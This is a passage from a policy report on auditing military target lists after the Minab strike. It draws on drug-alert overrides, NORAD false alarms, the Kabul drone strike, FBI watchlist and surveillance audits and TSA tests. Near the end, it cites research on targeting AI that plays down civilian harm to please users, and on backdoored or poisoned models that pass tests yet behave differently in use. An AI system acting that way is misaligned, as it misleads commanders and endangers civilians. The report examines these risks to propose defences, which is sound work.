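Researchers could measure all this because a missed cancer usually comes to light. The health service knows whom it screened and keeps the images, and a woman with a growing tumour will eventually see a doctor. A wrong strike may destroy the evidence and kill the people who could have reported it. Even when someone reports it, the military may not accept the claim, as the dispute over civilian deaths in Somalia shows. To get closer to the evidence that screening programmes have, a command would have to keep each target folder as it stood at approval and investigate a random sample of strikes, whether or not anyone had complained.

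### Drug warnings that doctors dismiss

Electronic prescribing software can warn a doctor that a drug may interact badly with another one or that the patient is allergic to it. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of the research, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such warnings. Many warnings concern small risks, or combinations that the patient has taken for years without trouble, and doctors who see dozens of these a day learn to click past them.

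Doctors often have information about a patient that the software lacks, so overriding an alert can be the right decision. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, found that doctors and other prescribers overrode about half of the alerts they received, and that about half of the overrides in a reviewed sample were appropriate.

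Sorting the warnings by severity seems to help. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two American hospitals whose software recognised the same dangerous drug combinations. At one, every warning interrupted doctors in the same way, and they accepted 34% of the most severe ones. At the other, the software sorted warnings into levels, and doctors accepted all of the most severe ones. That 100% is weak evidence about the doctors' judgement, because the software blocked those orders. But doctors there also accepted 29% of the less severe warnings that still interrupted them, compared with 10% at the first hospital.

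Blocking an order can also hurt patients. Strom and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert*, randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to work with or without a warning that was very hard to dismiss. The warning appeared when they tried to combine the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic, which together can cause dangerous bleeding. Clinicians who saw the warning dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the other group. The researchers ended the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed.

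A command could sort its warnings about old target records in the same way, locking the riskiest entries and adding only a note to the rest. Commanders reportedly bypassed such warnings before the Minab strike. A locked entry also needs a quick waiver for emergencies, as Strom's four patients show.

Commanders have weaker grounds than doctors for overriding a warning, though. A doctor may have just examined the patient, while a commander warned that a building's record is ten years old usually has no newer information about it.

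### Soviet missiles that weren't there

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles, showed the same thing. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him aboard.

Officers then contacted the stations that ran the warning satellites and radars. None had detected a launch, and within minutes the officers concluded that the alarm was false. Test data simulating a Soviet attack had entered the live warning computer by mistake. The screens at the three command posts agreed only because they all depended on that computer, so three posts offered little more confirmation than one. The satellites and radars collected data before it reached the computer, so the test data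 couldn't affect their readings.

On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines, and seconds later many more. Bomber crews started their engines. The duty staff phoned NORAD, whose sensors had detected nothing. The numbers on the screens also kept changing and didn't match those at the Pentagon. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

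Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater described the cause in their 1980 report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. To test its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent computer chip changed some of the zeros to twos.

After the 1979 alarm, NORAD set up a separate facility for tests, so simulated attacks no longer ran on the live system. After the 1980 alarms, it changed the line-testing messages so they no longer resembled attack reports, and it added checks for errors in the data it sent out. The separate test facility is also relevant to anyone who plants false entries in a target list to test reviewers, because the test list must never reach the system that assigns aircraft.

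Warning satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, while radars track the missile itself, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and a submarine-launched one could have taken much less. Officers still had time to check warnings with the sensor stations, though they also had an unusually strong reason to check, because a mistake could have started a nuclear war that killed millions on their own side.

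### Why some checks became routine

The Australian children's hospital told its nurses to check independently and gave them a flow chart that showed how. Almost none did, because talking to each other was quicker and nothing stopped them. The radar operators didn't need such an instruction, because they had their own equipment and couldn't copy the answer from NORAD's computer. Reviewers of a target list would probably also need sources and software that keep their checks separate, not just a written rule.

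Independent checks can still fail. Checking independently didn't clearly help the less experienced nurses in the simulation, and Germany's independent radiologists missed many cancers. As well as independence, a second checker needs the skill to recognise an error and evidence that shows it.

The more useful checks also tended to be selective. Nurses did better with the second checks they chose to make, in MASAI only the riskiest images went to two radiologists, and doctors paid more attention to warnings when the software separated severe risks from minor ones. These results don't prove that fewer checks are better. But a command with 500 analyst hours for 1,000 target entries may catch more errors by spending two hours on each of the 200 riskiest and six minutes on each of the rest than by spending half an hour on every entry.

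To choose those 200 well, the command needs to know which kinds of entry have turned out to be wrong. Radiologists eventually hear about many of the cancers they missed, and NORAD's officers knew within minutes that no missiles were coming. But an analyst who approves a wrong target may never find out, just as a nurse may never learn that a dose was slightly wrong.

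## How could a target list be audited by people trying to prove it wrong?

An adversarial audit can correct errors on a target list before anyone attacks the sites, and estimate how many errors remain. No armed force appears to have published the results of such an audit, so any design still needs testing on a real list.

### Choosing the entries

To audit a target list with 10,000 entries, auditors could freeze a copy and draw 300 entries at random, doing the draw themselves so that the command can't influence it. They could then pick another 200 that seem most likely to be wrong, or most likely to lead to many civilian deaths if they are wrong. These might be old records, buildings near homes, entries that rest on a single source, or entries that an officer released with a waiver.

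Every entry had the same chance of landing in the random sample, so the error rate there is a fair estimate for the whole list. The risky sample will probably yield more errors per hour, but its error rate is not a reliable guide to the other entries. If the auditors found three errors in the random 300 and 20 in the risky 200, their best estimate for the list would be 1%, or about 100 wrong entries. Combining the samples would give 4.6%, which is far too high.

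### Looking for evidence against each entry

The audit team should come from outside the command and report to someone who gains nothing from a longer list. It needs imagery analysts, people who read the local language and, if possible, someone who knows the area. For each entry, the team gets only the coordinates at first and writes down what it thinks is there. Then it opens the target folder and looks for evidence that the folder is wrong.

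Someone vetting the storehouse by the barracks looks for evidence that supports the description, and trucks at the loading doors seem to do so. An auditor asks what would be different if the building were now a clinic, which might have a new entrance from the street or a queue in the mornings. The auditor compares the latest image with one from the year the record was made, searches public maps and websites for the address in the local language, and checks whether any aid group has reported a site there. In Minab, an hour of this work would probably have exposed the error.

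Finding no evidence against an entry doesn't prove it right, because a clinic that opened last month may have no sign or website. Auditors therefore need to be able to mark an entry as wrong, confirmed by recent evidence, or unresolved. With each verdict, they should record which sources they opened, how old those sources were, and how long the search took. An unresolved entry should be locked until someone settles it, because the command will otherwise be tempted to count it as correct.

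An enemy could also plant false evidence, for example by labelling a barracks as a school on a public map. A label like that should prompt a closer look at the site, not automatic removal from the list.

### From one error to the others like it

When the auditors find an error, they lock the entry, and the organisation responsible for the record corrects it. If the site is protected, it also goes on the no-strike list. Staff must correct the entry in every system that holds a copy, since the analyst's remarks about Minab reportedly stayed in a system that wasn't connected to the main database.

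Correcting only the sampled entries leaves most of the errors on the list. If three errors in a sample of 300 mean about 100 on the whole list, about 97 remain after the correction. To find those, the auditors have to work out why each sampled entry was wrong and then look for others with the same problem. Perhaps two of the three were buildings that an army had fenced off and handed over to civilians. Two cases could be a coincidence, but staff could search the list for every building on the edge of a base and recheck them all. Rechecking 400 such buildings at thirty minutes each would take 200 hours, compared with 5,000 for the whole list.

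Before the audit, the command should decide what result would make it stop using the list. If it waits until the result is in and an attack is due the next day, almost any error rate can start to look acceptable.

### What a clean sample shows

The auditors might also find no errors at all in their 300 random entries. If p is the share of wrong entries on the list and n is the number the auditors check, then:

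chance of finding no errors = (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the entries on a list are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no errors. Auditors who find none can therefore be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than 1%. Statisticians have a shortcut for calculating this upper limit, called the rule of three: divide three by the number of entries checked. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3.

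A 1% error rate on a list of 10,000 means 100 wrong entries. The clean sample can't rule out that many, though it doesn't show that they exist. The table assumes auditors spend two hours on each entry.

| Entries checked without finding an error | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong entries this allows, of 10,000 | Audit hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 200 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 600 |
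| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 2,000 |

The rule works only if the draw is random and the list stays the same afterwards. It also assumes that auditors recognise every wrong entry they look at, which is unlikely. If they notice only 80% of errors, a clean sample of 300 allows an error rate of about 1.25%, or 125 wrong entries. The rate is an average for the whole list, so all the wrong entries could be in the same town.

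### Measuring how much the reviewers miss

Organisers can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by adding seeded errors to a test copy of the list. Say they plant 50 and the reviewers catch 40, which is 80%. In the same review, the reviewers also find 80 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the total is:

80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 real errors

So about 20 real errors remain. This estimate is rough because 50 seeded errors is a small sample. The reviewers' true catch rate could plausibly be from 66% to 90%, which would leave between 9 and 41 real errors.

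The calculation also depends on the seeded errors being as hard to find as the real ones. If reviewers caught 80% of the seeded errors but only 40% of the real ones, the 80 real errors they found would be out of 200, and 120 would remain. The most useful seeded errors copy mistakes that people have made before, such as missing that an office had moved down the street or that a barracks had closed. Organisers should work out a separate catch rate for each type of error, since reviewers may be good at spotting wrong coordinates but poor at spotting changes of use.

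Reviewers must not know which entries are false, and someone has to confirm that the 80 apparent errors are real. Seeding too many errors can also distort the test. If a list of 1,000 has only ten real errors, adding 50 raises the error rate from 1% to nearly 6%. People find common things more easily than rare ones, so the test would overstate how well the reviewers find errors.

Seeded errors must stay in the test copy. A convincing one describes a real school or clinic as a military site and gives its coordinates, so someone might attack the building if the entry got into the live list. Test data can reach a live system, as NORAD's false alarm of 1979 showed, so the test should run on separate computers. The organisers should keep a record of the false entries. Afterwards, they should search the live databases for each one and tell the reviewers which entries were false, in case someone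 remembers one and repeats it in a report.

### The Kabul drone strike

This kind of audit suits targets that stay on a list for weeks or years. It could not have prevented the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, because the target was a car that the Americans had first noticed that morning.

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had attacked the airport. In the 36 hours before the strike, American leaders at the airport and in the strike cell, the team that ran the strike, received more than 60 reports of further threats. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of CENTCOM, said at a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021) that several of these reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. Up to six drones were watching a compound that the Americans linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived, and a man in the compound handed its occupants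 a bag.

The cell followed the car for eight hours. In the afternoon, men loaded it with what the cell took to be explosives. At 4:53 pm, while the car was in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, a drone fired a missile at it. According to Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021), the strike killed the driver, Zemerai Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

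McKenzie stressed that this was "not a rushed strike", but he also said that the team lacked the time to study the driver's normal routine, which might have shown that he was an aid worker. The cell gathered more evidence over the eight hours but did not question its first idea. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the cell took notice when a computer bag changed hands on the 29th, because the airport bomber had used one. Office workers also carry computer bags. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. It continued after the strike, when the cell took a large fireball as a sign of explosives in the car. Investigators later concluded that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car.

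### A red team in the strike cell

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, had no connection to operations in Afghanistan when the Pentagon asked him to review the strike. He found no violation of law. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes him blaming "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". He recommended a procedure to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information with supporting teams, and a better check for civilians before a strike. The supporting teams could give the cell additional context only through a secure chat.

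Said proposed placing a red team in the strike cell to counter confirmation bias. The team would be one or more people whose job is to question the cell's conclusions. When the cell saw the car being loaded, the red team would point out that this "could be nefarious, if you will, but it could also be very benign".

A red team challenges one decision while others are making it. Auditors examine hundreds of entries that a command has already approved, with hours for each and no attack depending on their answer. The red team can review a proposed strike on a moving car, which an audit can't. But the red team works to the targeting cell's deadline, probably under the same commander, and sees mostly what the cell sees, so it can offer another interpretation of the video but will rarely have new facts.

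A red team might not have stopped the Kabul strike. An official told reporters that Said found better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike. When Said later studied the video without time pressure, he saw signs of a child at the compound two minutes before the launch, but a red team might easily have missed those signs too.

The best opportunity probably came at 9:35 in the morning, more than seven hours before the strike, when the car stopped at a compound that housed an office of Nutrition and Education International, an aid group. McKenzie said "we now know" about the office, which suggests that the cell didn't know at the time. If a red team had asked someone outside the cell to find out who worked there, it might have learned of an innocent reason for the driver's trips. A red team would need colleagues who could search public sources and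 aid groups' lists during the operation.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin endorsed Said's report and asked the commanders concerned for proposals. Said meant his recommendations only for quick defensive strikes in cities, because other strikes normally allow days to collect information. The Minab strike suggests that long preparation isn't enough if nobody has to challenge the record. There appear to be no public data on whether strike cells with a red team make fewer mistakes.

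### Testing the software at working speed

An audit finds wrong entries on the list, and testing the software can show why it keeps producing them. Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that companies mostly evaluate their language models in controlled settings, which reveal little about work under pressure in a military hierarchy. They want states to test the model together with its data, screens, operators, their commanders and the pace of the work.

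Auditors could plant known errors in two similar test lists and have a targeting cell review them with its usual software, one at 20 entries an hour and the other at 200. If the cell caught 80% of the planted errors at the slower pace and 40% at the faster one, the commander would know how many more errors get through when review speeds up. Testing the model alone would not show this difference, because its output doesn't depend on how fast people review it.

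A Pentagon claim discussed by Shoker and Dorsey shows why such a test is needed. The Pentagon reported that an additional map layer for Maven and an AI assistant, both developed by its civilian-protection centre, cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified the claim, and it doesn't show whether the faster check is as accurate.

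Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, propose realistic simulations with time pressure and a risk of escalation. They also worry about software that learns the wrong goal. A system might favour easily confirmed targets over more important ones, or play down expected civilian harm because that's what its users want to hear. Counting wrong entries wouldn't reveal the first problem, because every easy target on the list could be correctly identified.

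### Repeating the tests after the software is in use

Tests can miss problems that appear only in real use. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, imagines a chatbot that helps officers analyse targets and has done well in every test. In an actual operation, officers under pressure write urgent messages, and the chatbot responds by putting speed before accuracy. A month later, an outside organisation reports that many of the approved targets were civilian. Kwik notes that testers might not have discovered this even in a stressful simulation, because people who know they are in a simulation may write differently.

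Kwik therefore wants armed forces to keep assessing a system after they start using it. They would repeat the legal review when they learn something important, and use reports of failures to decide how, or whether, to keep using the system. Belgium's armed forces must already re-evaluate a weapon if relevant new information appears after the first review. Deciding when to repeat a review is harder for software that changes in many small steps. A command could repeat the seeded-error test after every update and at fixed intervals, with new errors each time so that nobody learns the answers.

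Kwik accepts that the first accident may be unavoidable and concentrates on preventing the next one. But in his example, the armed forces learn of the problem only after people have died. Regular audits could give them some of the same information earlier, by catching wrong entries before anyone is harmed. He also assumes that armed forces act in good faith, but a command that doesn't look for mistakes won't learn from them.

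An enemy may cause errors on purpose by corrupting a model's training data, feeding it misleading information during operations, or tampering with the model itself. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a model altered in this way could behave normally in tests, and that such hidden behaviour can survive attempts to expose it. A good test result therefore can't rule out tampering. It helps to keep checking the targets the system proposes in real operations, using sources the enemy could not have corrupted in the same way.

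### Can Palantir check its own product?

The tool that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike looks for anything that would disqualify a target, and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. An unnamed person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but the account relies on that one source and doesn't include how many entries the tool examined, how many of its warnings were right or how many errors it missed.

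There are good reasons for a supplier to build such a tool. Palantir knows the software best, and the tool can check every entry on a list, whereas auditors can check only a sample. The company also has a commercial reason to prevent another Minab. By November 2026 it was emphasising civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

But the tool works inside Maven and may rely on the same records. If no record lists a school, there may be no inconsistency for the tool to find. Palantir also has a lot to lose from a bad result. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of its Maven contract to $1.3 billion, and in March 2026 it decided to give the system stable long-term funding, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Other governments are buying Maven too. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with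 AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported on 30 November that Poland had signed a contract for it. If allies use the same tool to check their lists, they may all miss the same kind of error.

A supplier can therefore check its own product but shouldn't certify it. An outside team could test the tool with planted errors that Palantir has never seen and report to the Pentagon and Congress what share it caught. The Pentagon's AI office, which was due to take over oversight of Maven last spring, is the obvious internal candidate, but its head demonstrated Maven at a Palantir event that March. An inspector general would be more independent, as Said was in the Kabul case, though the team would need people who understand the software.

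### Secrecy

A target list is among a military's most closely guarded secrets, and every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Searching for the targets can also reveal information about the list, because whoever runs a map service might notice someone looking up 300 addresses in one country in the same week.

These are reasons to keep the team small and to have it download maps of whole regions instead of looking up single buildings. An audit is still possible, because outsiders with security clearances can do it. The Los Angeles Times reports that former senior officers employed by Palantir already work inside CENTCOM's headquarters with high-level clearances.

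The Kabul case also shows that the military can publish some results. Said's full report was classified to protect sources and methods, but the Pentagon released a one-page summary, according to The Intercept (2021). JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) describes how 66 redacted pages of a separate CENTCOM investigation became public in January 2023, after the New York Times sued for them. For an audit, a command could publish the sample size, the number of errors and the reviewers' catch rate without naming any targets. Outsiders would still have to trust the auditors about the evidence behind those numbers.

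### Scarce analysts

Auditing 500 entries at two hours each takes 1,000 hours, or about a month for six people. Those people could otherwise be preparing targets or watching for missile launches. During a war, a command might audit only 20 entries a week. After 15 weeks it would have covered 300, although the list would have changed in the meantime.

The people with the most relevant experience have become scarcer because of the Pentagon's own decisions. Its civilian-protection centre shrank from roughly 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to Shoker and Dorsey. Nine people could finish the 1,000 hours in about three weeks if they did nothing else. A military that can staff attacks on 1,000 targets in a day could find the people for this work in peacetime, but it would have to protect their posts from further cuts.

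### Audits that make a bad list look good

The most serious objection is that an audit could make a dangerous list look safe. If auditors found no errors in 300 entries, a commander might conclude that the whole list is correct, when it could still contain 100 wrong targets. Something similar reportedly happened with Lavender, which the army approved for general use after checking a sample.

To reduce this danger, auditors who find no errors in a sample should always report how many errors the full list could still contain and what share of errors they catch. The result should expire when the command adds a large batch of new targets or lowers the software's threshold. An audit can't replace the duty to verify each target before an attack, and even an accurate list doesn't show that the attacks on it would be proportionate.

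## What have audits of watchlists, surveillance applications and airport screening found?

The US terrorist watchlist is secret, many agencies contribute to it, and the people on it can't see the evidence against them. Target lists share these features, so audits of the watchlist give some idea of what auditors might find in a target list. Inspectors have also examined FBI applications for secret surveillance, which were supposed to have a document supporting every fact, and have sent undercover testers through airport checkpoints.

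### Errors left after a check

The FBI's Terrorist Screening Center merged at least a dozen older lists into one. By April 2007 the list held 724,442 records, nearly five times as many as three years earlier. Each nomination was supposed to pass two reviews, one at the FBI or the National Counterterrorism Center and another at the screening center, before it reached the systems that border officers, visa staff and police use.

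In 2007 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General tested 105 records that the center's staff had already put through their usual checks. It found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of them. In 35 records, identifying details didn't match those in another agency's database. Seven records were missing from at least one screening system where they belonged, and five gave officers the wrong instructions for handling the person. Many of these faults were clerical, so the result doesn't mean that 38% of the people listed were innocent.

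For these checks, some of the center's analysts read all the documents behind a record, while others relied on a summary. The analysts had only a few days of training before working alone, and the center had no regular way of evaluating their work.

A more thorough review cut the No Fly list from 71,872 records to 34,230. The center went through the whole list between July 2006 and January 2007, after a White House committee issued guidance on who belonged on it. Staff recommended moving 22,412 records to a list for extra screening and found that another 5,086 didn't need to be on either list. Some of the people removed may have qualified under an earlier reading of the rules, so the reduction isn't an error rate.

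The inspector general tested 15 records from this review and found no errors. A clean sample of 15 is still consistent with an error rate of up to 18%. But at the 38% rate, the chance of drawing 15 clean records would have been less than one in 1,000, so the thorough review probably did leave fewer errors. The inspector general checked whether the databases agreed and whether staff had carried out each decision, but not whether the decision was right.

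The center had 34 people working on data quality in March 2007. If they had all worked only on the No Fly list for the whole period, they would have had about half an hour for each record. They had other duties, so the actual time per record was probably lower unless other staff helped.

The center found errors faster than it fixed them, often because it needed the agency that had supplied the record to resolve the problem. Between November 2006 and March 2007, the backlog of unresolved problems grew from 177 to 2,514. In a sample of 51 problems, each stayed open for an average of 80 days. A target list could develop the same backlog if auditors send corrections to a busy intelligence agency, which is a good reason to lock a questioned entry until the agency responds.

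The center had also closed 388 complaints by February 2007, and 45% of the watchlist records it reviewed because of them needed changing or deleting. People who complain aren't a random sample, so the rate for the whole list could be quite different.

The screening center agreed to all 18 recommendations in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of the Terrorist Screening Center* (2007). The next audit tested a different part of the process, so its results can't show whether the 38% figure fell.

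### How names get on the list and how they leave

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009) examined 216 terrorism investigations at FBI offices in Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis. FBI agents generally had to nominate a suspect to the watchlist when they opened a case and remove the name when they closed it.

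| | Adding a name | Removing a name |
|---|---|---|
| Field office's deadline | 10 working days | None until August 2008 |
| Done late | 78% of 95 nominations | 72% of 85 closed cases |
| Average time when late | 42 days | 60 days |
| Not done at all, against policy | 15% of 216 investigations | 8% of 85 closed cases |

Removals had no deadline, so the auditors judged them by the ten days allowed for nominations. By that standard, the FBI was about as bad at adding names as at removing them. People whose names matched those of nine suspects listed late tried to cross a US border at least ten times before the FBI added the names. Officials also encountered nine people a total of 13 times after the FBI should have removed them, and at least six of those encounters delayed someone's journey.

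The reasons were mostly mundane. One agent told the auditors he had forgotten the paperwork for a nomination, and another said he must have forgotten to submit a removal form, according to the Los Angeles Times article *FBI terrorist watch list errors cited*. Agents also disagreed about whether to send the removal form when they asked to close a case or after headquarters approved the closure.

The worst delays involved records that no longer had an active terrorism case. Nearly 24,000 of the FBI's 68,669 listed identities had outdated case labels or labels unrelated to terrorism. The auditors checked 101 people with such labels at the three offices and found that 59 should no longer have been listed. They had stayed on the list for an average of 1,112 days after their cases closed. Two of them were dead, and officials had stopped or screened ten of the others a total of 49 times.

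Some watchlist records had never been linked to a case. One FBI official estimated that the bureau's fingerprint division had nominated to the watchlist about 50,000 people detained by the US military in Afghanistan and Iraq. The division saw itself as a conduit for the Pentagon and didn't review each nomination. It had no active process for updating or removing the names. FBI hostage rescue teams also collected fingerprints abroad, and their officials didn't know that this had put people on the watchlist.

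Outdated targets are more like these records than like the ordinary cases. When an agent closes an investigation, that gives the agent a reason to remove the name, even if the agent forgets. When an army moves out of a storehouse, nothing in the targeting staff's own work prompts a correction. A review date would provide that prompt, if each entry also had an owner who had to act on it.

The FBI set a ten-day deadline for removal forms in August 2008 and later said it had addressed all 16 of the audit's recommendations, partly through more training. The list kept growing, from about 400,000 people in September 2008 to more than one million by the time of the latest official review, which the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published on 23 January 2025. About 6,000 of those listed were Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need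 for Major Overhaul*. The board, which oversees US counterterrorism programmes, recommended ways to improve the list's integrity.

The board was in a poor position to follow them up. The Record reported that the White House had told three board members to resign by the end of that day or be fired, and that the board needs at least three members to start a new inquiry. In April 2026 it had one member left, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

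### A document behind every fact

To search or wiretap a suspected spy or terrorist in the United States, the FBI applies to a secret court. The suspect doesn't know about the application and has no lawyer at the hearing, so the judge depends on the government's facts. In November 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded in 2001 with the Woods procedures, which were meant to make every application "scrupulously accurate".

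Under these procedures, the agent on the case compiles a "Woods file" with a document supporting each factual statement in the application. A supervisor reviews the file and signs a form confirming that every statement has support. Headquarters verifies some facts itself. If the FBI wants to renew the surveillance, normally after 90 days, the agent must verify all the old facts again and any new ones.

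Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's inspector general, tested how well this worked by reviewing 29 applications from eight field offices, after finding serious errors in four others from one investigation. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) reported that the FBI couldn't find the original Woods file for four of the 29 and didn't know whether three of those files had ever existed. The other 25 applications all contained statements that their files contradicted or didn't clearly support. They averaged about 20 problems each, and one had about 65.

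The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) gives the final results. After further checks, the Justice Department reported 209 errors in the 29 applications to the court. In another 209 instances, the file lacked proper support, but the FBI later found support elsewhere. The FBI also searched for the Woods files of more than 7,000 applications, and at least 183 were missing or incomplete.

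The department judged only four of the 209 errors to be material, meaning that they could have influenced the court, and concluded that none had changed the outcome. In one of the four, the application said that a suspect had expressed support for an organisation but left out evidence that he was trying to provoke the police. Many of the errors that the department called non-material were wrong dates or misquotations, but another was a claim that a suspect was returning from a country of particular concern to counterintelligence staff, when his file placed him on a different continent. The department had filed the applications itself, and the inspector general didn't judge which errors were material.

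A low error rate per fact can still leave most files with a mistake. In the first 14 surveillance applications it rechecked, the FBI counted about 2,651 factual statements and 64 errors, or 2.4%. The applications averaged about 190 statements each, so if errors fell at random, only about one application in 100 would have none. At the same error rate, a target folder with 20 facts would have a 39% chance of containing at least one mistake. Most such mistakes would be harmless, but a commander couldn't use the overall rate to identify the harmful ones.

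### Why the earlier reviews hadn't raised the alarm

The FBI and the Justice Department were already checking a sample of approved applications every year. Horowitz looked at 34 reports from these reviews, covering 42 applications from the same eight offices. The reviewers had found about 390 problems across 39 of the applications. They had therefore caught much of what was wrong, but they recorded only about nine problems per application, compared with about 20 in Horowitz's sample.

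Part of the gap probably arose because field offices knew in advance which application the reviewers would examine and had time to collect documents for it. The reviewers checked whether support for each fact existed by the time of the review, while Horowitz checked whether it was in the Woods file, where the agent and supervisor should have put it before the application went to court. An agent who had skipped that step could pass the earlier reviews by finding the documents afterwards.

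Nobody at FBI headquarters had put the results together either, so each office could treat its errors as local mistakes. FBI lawyers in the field sent in their reports, but headquarters tracked them only to confirm that the reviews had taken place. The field lawyers' results accounted for about 250 of the 390 problems, but the Justice Department's lawyers, who were supposed to help decide which errors were material, didn't formally receive them.

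The supervisor's check usually left only a signature, so the auditors couldn't tell whether a supervisor had compared each fact with its document or just signed the form. Supervisors also knew the case and could easily believe a statement without looking it up. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General therefore recommended that the FBI consider having someone independent verify the file.

Even the search for missing files produced a misleading result. The FBI had offices rebuild incomplete files, and the department then told the court that all files were "accounted for", without saying how many had needed rebuilding. Auditors of a target list should copy the folders before announcing which ones they will examine, because staff may otherwise repair them before the audit.

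### What changed at the FBI

The FBI director ordered more than 40 corrective actions in December 2019. Since July 2021, the case agent has normally sworn to the facts in an application. Previously, a headquarters manager did so, relying on the agent's word. Justice Department lawyers planned to stop telling field offices in advance which applications they would review, and they began checking the Woods files themselves. In May 2020 they also started checking whether applications had left out important facts, such as evidence in the suspect's favour, which the Woods procedures had never tested for.

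The last of these changes may be the most useful for targeting, because an analyst can have a supporting document for every statement in a folder and still leave out a colleague's note that the building has become a school.

The 2021 audit can't show whether the reforms worked, because all 29 applications predated them. Regular reviews of Section 702 searches made it possible to track the searches' failure rate over several years. The inspector general could do the same for surveillance applications by repeating the 2021 test on applications filed after July 2021.

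### Undercover tests at airports

Inspectors can test airport screening directly by sending someone through the checkpoint, instead of relying on records. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. With three detections in 70 tests, the true detection rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 1% to 12%.

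The department reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, and ordered new training for screeners. After another round of tests in 2017, ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80%. This figure and the earlier one both came from leaks about classified tests, and the two rounds may have differed in difficulty, so the apparent improvement is weak evidence that testing and retraining helped. Screeners apparently still missed most of the test items.

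One reason for slow progress may be that finding a weakness doesn't ensure that it gets fixed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2019 that the TSA had used a formal process to address nine weaknesses found in covert tests, but had not formally resolved any of them by September 2018.

Screeners also face a more frequent test. Software occasionally inserts a false picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. These seeded errors in live work give screeners feedback within seconds. They also make threat images less rare, which should help screeners keep looking. But scores could rise partly because screeners learn to recognise the stock pictures, and the test covers only the X-ray image, not the search that should follow. The GAO found in 2016 that the TSA's data from these tests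 were incomplete and that the agency could make better use of them in training.

A targeting staff could copy this quick feedback, but only on a separate practice list, since seeded errors must stay off the live one.

### Which conditions could a target list meet?

| | Who tested | Could staff prepare? | What the public learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchlist audits | Justice Department inspector general | Little, because records showed when staff had acted | Sample sizes and error rates | The FBI removed names and changed its deadlines |
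| Routine reviews of surveillance applications | FBI and Justice Department lawyers | Yes, they had advance notice | Totals, after the inspector general reported them | Mostly local corrections |
| Inspector general's review of the same system | Justice Department inspector general | Less, because the original file was what counted | Error counts and examples | The court ordered the department to assess the errors |
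| Covert airport tests | Homeland Security inspector general | No | Leaked failure rates | The TSA lost its acting head and retrained screeners |

A military could meet several of these conditions. The Justice Department's inspector general worked with classified files and still published sample sizes, error rates and disguised examples. An inspector of target lists could likewise choose which entries to check without telling the command.

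It would be harder to attach consequences to an audit of military targeting. When Horowitz reported his findings, the surveillance court issued orders to the Justice Department within four days, and the department knew that the same judges would decide its next application. No outside judge approves a target list. The nearest substitute would be an error limit that the command sets for itself before the audit.

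A target list would also lack the complaints that exposed so many faulty watchlist records. Someone who keeps missing flights can guess what is wrong and write to the government, but the staff of a clinic have no reason to suspect that their building is on a target list. A command could partly make up for this by inviting aid groups and local authorities to report protected sites, and checking each one against the list. It wouldn't have to reveal what it found, just as the Terrorist Screening Center corrects its records after complaints without telling people whether they were ever on the list.

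## Who could make these safeguards binding, and would they last?

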